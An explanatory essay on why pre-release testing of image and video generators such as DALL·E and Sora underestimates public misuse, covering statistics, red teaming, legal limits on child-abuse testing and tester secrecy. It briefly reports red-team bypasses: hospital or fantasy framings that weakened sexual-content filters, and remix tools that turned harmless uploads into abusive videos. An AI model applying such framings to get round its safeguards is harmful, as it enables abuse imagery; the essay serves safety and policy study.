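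The preview's violation rate would have been a poor forecast of public misuse even with a better denominator. OpenAI had chosen its first users, and many of them had professional reputations to protect. They would lose their accounts for a confirmed violation, while other people were still waiting for access. OpenAI had also asked them not to share realistic pictures that included faces. Jang says this request was made because of the model's biases and thought the request had limited harm, which is plausible. But non-consensual intimate imagery and political fakes both need realistic faces, so the preview could provide little evidence about either.

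The number of testers matters too. If one in a thousand eventual users would abuse the model, a random group of 400 would have a 67% chance of containing no abusers. A group of employees and invited academics would be even less likely to contain one.

Early users are much better at revealing problems that arise without bad intentions than at revealing deliberate misuse. In the trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures, some of which appeared although the user had not named anyone. The company responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished pictures. A small trial was enough to expose this problem because ordinary users often ask for pictures of famous people. Few ask for a naked picture of a classmate, so forecasts based on their behaviour mainly underestimate harms that depend on a malicious minority.

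### What 15,000 tests can rule out

Suppose testers try a system many times and it never fails. The true failure rate may be zero, but it may also be too low to have shown up yet. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

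(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation, known as the rule of three, gives a 95% upper confidence limit, and the true rate may be far below it.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 200,000 |
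| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 500,000 | About 1 in 167,000 | 600 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

Sora's expert testers produced just over 15,000 videos. Even if every one had been harmless, the failure rate could still have been high enough to produce 20,000 failures in 100 million uses. A forecaster who inferred a failure rate of zero from those tests would have been too optimistic.

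The record was not clean, however. OpenAI reports that testers could weaken the safeguards against sexual content by setting a scene in a hospital or a fantasy world, until the company added further protection. OpenAI also kept changing the safeguards during testing. Tests of a September version are weak evidence about the December one, so fewer than 15,000 trials apply to the product that went on sale. If only a tenth of them did, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise to 1 in 500, even with a clean record. Dividing the tests among sexual content, violence, self-harm and other categories raises the limit for each category further.

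The 500,000 requests from artists provide less certainty than their number suggests because they came from only about 300 people. Whether someone asks for abusive material depends mostly on the person, so 1,600 harmless requests from one illustrator are closer to one observation than to 1,600. By the rule of three, if none of the 300 artists had misused Sora, up to 1% of similar users might still do so. The public differed from the artists, but even a 1% rate would mean 10,000 people misusing it among the million who downloaded the Sora 2 app in its first days.

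### Why testers' prompts are not a sample of later use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble later use, an assumption that expert testers deliberately break. Each attempt by Sora's testers depended on the one before. They learned which words triggered the filters and tried other phrasings, then used their most worrying result as the starting point for something worse, reaching material that no single prompt could produce.

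Red teaming with adversarial prompts is a good way to find weaknesses, and that was its purpose for DALL·E 3. OpenAI wrote that red teaming is "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment of all possible risks". The share of adversarial prompts that succeed is higher than the failure rate in ordinary use, and it may be lower than the rate for a determined abuser, who can copy a working method from a forum.

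The mix of topics that testers try can make a forecast too low or too high. Suppose a filter misses 1% of violent requests and 3% of sexual ones. If testers try equal numbers of each, they will measure an overall failure rate of 2%. After release, the same filter will have a failure rate of 2.8% if nine in ten forbidden requests are sexual, or 1.2% if nine in ten are violent.

Early users' habits also shape developers' automatic tests. OpenAI built its tests for Sora from the artists' requests, the expert testers' attacks and prompts written by the language model GPT-4. It treated the artists' requests, the best data it had, as a guide to real use. But if no artist or tester tried a kind of abuse, the tests could include it only if GPT-4 wrote a prompt for it.

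### Testing a model before it is a product

Early in 2024, outside testers tried Sora without the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. Such a test shows what the model can do if every filter fails, but it overstates what people will get from the finished product. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran the testers' prompts through a "helpful-only" version, which complies with requests instead of refusing them, and measured how much of the output the public version's filters would have caught. This is a sensible way to test filters, but forecasts based on the raw output would overestimate misuse of the hosted product. For a model with open weights, the raw output would be the more relevant evidence.

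Leaving out the rest of the product, such as Sora 2's social feed and likeness feature, has the opposite effect. OpenAI's testers did examine product-level safeguards, but the published results concern single videos, judged by their frames, captions and sound, and do not measure how users would behave towards one another. A few dozen testers could hardly have reproduced an app in which strangers copied each other's ideas and competed for attention. After the launch, strangers turned volunteers' likenesses into fetish videos.

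Testers can find more kinds of misuse when they have access to more of the product. The first Sora had tools for blending, remixing and extending videos, and testers found that they could use them to turn a harmless upload into sexual, violent or deceptive material. They would have missed this problem if they could only enter written prompts. OpenAI learned from their findings that it needed stronger filters.

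Forecasts also depend on how testers reach the model. Testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and an API, and OpenAI warned that results could differ because the two had different safeguards. The examples in the system card come from ChatGPT, so a forecast based on them would have underestimated misuse on Bing, where ChatGPT's refusals did not apply.

Testing an open-weight model before release will tend to understate its eventual misuse, because other people will build on it with tools that testers can't try because they don't exist yet. For example, Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, a month before DreamBooth made it easy to add a private person's face.

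### Tests that the law forbids

The most serious gap concerns child sexual abuse material. Testing directly whether a model will make it means trying to generate it, and a successful test may be a crime. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that US federal law gives companies and researchers no protection for such tests. Arkansas has an exception for adversarial testing, but it can't protect anyone from stricter federal law.

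The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends tests that reflect how offenders really behave, but within legal limits that offenders do not observe. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies the problem at Stanford, told Mithani that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs".

When developers cannot test a misuse directly, they test something related. For Sora, OpenAI published the accuracy of software that recognises children in pictures, which correctly identified 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children. This result is useful because OpenAI rejects uploads that show children, but it is not the probability that someone could make abuse material with Sora. OpenAI publishes no such probability, and it says that it followed legal restrictions in its child safety tests.

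Another indirect method is to test separately whether a model can produce each element of an abusive image. Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, suggests that a model that can draw a child and a naked adult can also combine the two. This may overstate the risk for a hosted product, whose filters might still catch the combination. But a developer who removed most pictures of children from the training data could not safely conclude that the model was unable to make abuse material. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from a model whose training data had lost about 94% of the images of a concept such as children. The model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

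The law slows down even specialists. To find out how their own detection models perform, Thorn's engineers have to wait for results from partners who are allowed to handle the material. David Rust-Smith, one of those engineers, said that Thorn would do more testing of AI models if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Forecasters can easily mistake a missing test result in a system card for a sign of low risk, which biases their forecasts downward for a harm that hotlines were already recording in large numbers. They would do better to rely on how offenders used earlier models.

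### Britain's authorised testers

The British government has moved further than the American one. In November 2025 David Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing for child sexual abuse imagery or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed (Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The government proposed to let ministers authorise testers. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, authorised testers could include technology companies and child safety charities, and could examine a model before its release.

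The proposal also covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images of adults. Testers have more lawful options with adults because an adult colleague, unlike a child, can consent to having their face used to test a "nudify" tool.

The measure became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, and the relevant power came into force on 29 June. A tester is protected only once a minister has used the power to make regulations and then authorised the tester. The regulations need Parliament's approval, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). They may attach conditions and fees, and may make it a crime to break the conditions.

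The same Act makes it an offence to possess or supply an AI model adapted to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that ministers could use the testing defence to let suitable organisations hold such models and study what they can do. This would help forecasters, because offenders often adapt a general model after its release. Without a defence, researchers who held adapted models to study this risk could be committing an offence once the provision took effect. In July 2026 the published text of the Act still marked the offence as not yet in force.

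A British defence also does nothing for a tester in California who has to obey American law.

### Proposals to protect testers

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow law that would let AI companies test for child abuse material without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that the Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute. The department took a similar step in 2022, when it stopped treating good-faith security research as a crime under the main federal anti-hacking law. But a later administration can withdraw a letter or an executive order, and private agreements with individual companies would not cover the whole industry.

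The main objection to protecting testers is that an offender could pose as a safety researcher. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only a company's employees and people under contract to it. That would help developers make better forecasts, but it would exclude academics who want to check those forecasts without the company's permission.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise that people who test AI systems in good faith will not be punished for it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief by people behind the letter, points out that AI safety researchers lack protections that researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software have. It adds that developers advertise results from their internal red teaming that nobody outside can validate.

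The legal risk goes beyond child abuse material. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the US Copyright Office acknowledged the gap in legal protection but gave AI testers no exemption from the law against breaking digital locks. Researchers who study bias or deception rather than security may be especially exposed. Adversarial tests also often break a developer's terms of use, which allows the developer to close the tester's account.

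After the wave of sexualised pictures from Grok, Pfefferkorn repeated her appeal to Congress in the New York Times. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, agreed with her about the law but doubted that xAI was much interested in making its model safer. That doubt is fair, because nothing in child protection law stopped xAI from testing, with adult volunteers, whether strangers could use Grok to undress them in pictures. Removing a legal obstacle to testing doesn't by itself give a company a reason to test.

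### What testers may not say

Some testers learn things about a model that forecasters outside the company that made it never hear. While DALL·E 2 was in closed testing, OpenAI usually kept "a tight lid" on the kinds of results that testers could share, according to Vice. If testers can publish attractive pictures but not disturbing ones, the model will look more capable and less dangerous to outsiders than it is.

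On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora protested OpenAI's restrictions by putting up a web page through which anyone could make videos with the model. OpenAI suspended access within hours. In an open letter, the artists complained that hundreds of people were testing the product without pay and that OpenAI had to approve each video before they could share it. They thought the programme was more about publicity than about art or criticism. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback.

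The artists' protest shows that the videos outsiders saw were a selection. The artists were protesting about pay and control, and their protest isn't evidence that OpenAI suppressed a warning about misuse. The OpenAI system card, published 13 days after the protest, describes what the company learned from its artists but doesn't mention the dispute.

The card thanks the expert testers by name and adds that taking part "is not an endorsement" of OpenAI's deployment plans. Their names are therefore not evidence that they expected little misuse, and some may have expected a great deal.

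### Forecasting from selected pictures

People without access to a model have to judge it by what others show them. A WIRED article excerpted in Machine Learning Times describes how realistic pictures from a few early testers of DALL·E 2 gave the impression that the model could draw almost anything. The pictures included many koalas and pandas but no human faces.

Limited access can mislead a forecaster in both directions. Someone who sees only the best of many attempts will overestimate how easily a propagandist could get a usable picture, and may raise a false alarm. If the images include no faces, the forecaster may underestimate the danger to real people.

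*What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* draws on what were probably dozens of hours of testing by one invited user. It describes the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths, and the user offered to try prompts that readers suggested. This partly solved the problem, because outsiders could choose the test instead of relying on results that others had selected. But the user still had to follow OpenAI's content policy, so readers couldn't find out this way how the model would respond to a serious attempt at abuse.

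### Why developers limit access, and what could correct the errors

Starting small limits the damage from a flaw and lets developers learn. OpenAI said in July 2022 that the preview had helped it improve its filters and that wider access would let it learn more about real use. Miles Brundage of OpenAI told Vox that many problems are impossible to predict, which makes experience with real users valuable. Vox doubted that this justified releasing a model whose main problems OpenAI already knew about, but Brundage's point about forecasting is hard to dispute.

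A staged release can correct some of the bias if each new group is more like the public than the last. In May 2022 OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E 2. Reaching a million users at that rate would have taken 19 years, so the company was bound to speed up, and the largest jump in users would come when it had data only from the smaller groups. It could have learned more from the early stages by drawing names from the waiting list at random. If one in a thousand people on the list were an abuser, a random 10,000 would include about ten. Those ten might still behave well while access was scarce, and people who join a waiting list may differ from those who come later. Staging is also useless once the weights are public.

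Recruiting more testers helps most when they know different things. A teacher who has dealt with bullying, or a moderator who has worked on fetish forums, would have been more likely than another 300 film-makers to ask OpenAI what a hostile stranger could do with an open cameo. Such testers need pay and psychological support, and a company may prefer not to hear some of what they know before a launch because it is so unpleasant.

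The easiest remedy is to ask testers for the same sealed, dated probabilities that would allow lists of harms to be tested fairly. If an independent body held the forecasts and published them a year later, readers could see whether the testers had failed to foresee the videos of dead celebrities on Sora 2 or whether they had warned OpenAI and it launched anyway. The main obstacle is that a company's lawyers will not welcome a dated document in which its own testers put the chance of serious harm at 80%, because it could show that the company launched despite a warning.
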